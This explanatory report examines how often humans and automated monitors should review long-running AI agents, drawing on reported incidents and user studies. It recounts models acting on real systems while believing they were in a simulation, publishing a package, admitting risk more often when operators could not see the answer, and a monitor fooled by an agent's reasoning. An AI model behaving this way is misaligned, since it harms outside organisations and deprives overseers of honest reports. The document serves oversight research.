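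Anthropic also replayed the run up to many different points and asked the model each time whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the package it was close to zero. A stop at the first surprise would therefore have been much more likely to draw an admission than a stop halfway through. The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and 13% otherwise, so a reviewer should examine the evidence as well as ask the agent.

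Reminding the model to use only the systems named in its task worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. When an agent needs to stop, it is safer for the harness to halt it than to add a warning and let it continue.

Another of the models, which Anthropic used only for internal research, checked whether the internet was real before continuing, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

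The same model behaved much better when Anthropic allowed it to end the task. The original test had shut down the model's target partway through, so the model couldn't finish. In replays from that moment, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns every time. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Letting an agent stop itself takes little extra work, but the command needs to be tested.

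These cases come from an unusual setting in which the models had instructions to attack something, the prompts gave them false information about the internet, and one fictional target shared its name with a real company. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models did better in simulations of the test. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

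### How long nobody noticed

The earliest of the first three cases date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The fourth happened in January and came to light in August, six to eight months later. Anthropic hasn't published a date for the Mythos 5 run, and the AI Incident Database (2026) uses the day of the announcement instead. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

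Anthropic had records of the runs throughout, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, for most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of those records after the fact. Reviewing every eight hours would have meant at least one review during even the shortest run. Instead, the delay depended on when another company's announcement prompted someone to look.

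### How often people step in

In ordinary work, people already interrupt agents fairly often, but not on a schedule. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, its researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the interventions corrected an error, and some may only have added a preference or answered a question.

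Coding agents need human help less often than they did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. Each time researchers stepped in to help, they also had a chance to notice other problems. As agents need less help, these accidental checks become rarer, and a company that wants to keep them will have to schedule reviews.

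The right number of stops also depends on the job. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They failed about 3.6 times as often at the second kind. If errors per hour differed by the same factor, the second kind would need reviews about twice as often under the model.

### Approving without looking

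Asking a user to approve every action in advance doesn't reliably catch errors early, because in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but the difference suggests that users pay more attention when there is something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

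To test how well people review permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

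This decline undermines another assumption of the interval model, that p stays the same however often the reviewer checks. Suppose a reviewer who checks every three hours finds 17% of errors at each check, while one who checks every hour gets tired and finds only 5%. Reviewing three times as often would then increase the average delay from about 16 hours to 19.5 hours.

The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a file. They were also judging single commands rather than several hours of work. Still, Anthropic acknowledges similar mistakes by its own staff. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. By spring, flawed tasks were appearing faster than people could filter or fix them.

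### The case for checking every step automatically

If human reviewers are slow, expensive and easily bored, it may be better to keep a complete log and have software review every step. An automatic check costs so little that T, the interval between checks, can be the length of a single action. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute and each check has only a 10% chance of finding an existing error. The average delay before an error is found is 9.5 minutes, compared with 12 hours for a person who checks every eight hours and finds half the existing errors each time. An automatic check can also block an action before it does any harm.

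Anthropic's experiment supports this argument. Its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. The human testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands it missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so adding human review would have stopped only six more.

Real sessions showed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users mostly chose the mode themselves, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic also makes the product it tested, and an AI model graded the sessions.

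Automatic review can be fast, and it can cover far more than people can read. The public software library's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn until late July that its model had published it. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

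However, the 9.5-minute figure depends on each check being independent, and a program that misjudges an action once will probably misjudge the next one for the same reason. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads records afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, because in the run where the internal research model eventually recognised a real company, the monitor relied on that model's written admission and would probably have missed the incident without it.

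The classifier that Claude Code uses in automatic mode also gave uneven results. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked like a normal test. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built it after they were discovered, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle something new.

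Checking individual steps can also miss a problem in the work as a whole, such as forty harmless edits based on a wrong diagnosis. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the actions in a run as long as Mythos 5's, it would raise about 19 false alarms for someone to review, which could lead to the same habit of approving without looking. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

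### An experiment that could decide

No published study compares the two approaches on long runs. The test with 1,053 people used one obviously dangerous command per session, which suits a program that checks commands one at a time. A fairer experiment would randomly assign several hundred long runs to automatic review of every step, human review at planned stops, or both. Each group would have the same budget, so the group with both would have less to spend on each kind of review.

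The researchers would plant several kinds of error, including a dangerous command, a false assumption in the first hour, a restriction missing from a summary, and a series of small changes that are harmful only together. In some runs, the agent's reasoning should include a convincing but wrong excuse for its actions. Independent experts would then examine a random sample of the finished work in detail to look for errors the researchers had not planted.

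The main results would be how much work the agent did between each error and its discovery, how much harm was done by then, and how many false alarms there were. If automatic review found every kind of error at least as early as people did, and the group with both did no better, a company would have little reason to keep routine stops for human review. If people mainly caught the false assumptions and the combined changes, the company could let software check single commands and have people review the work as a whole.
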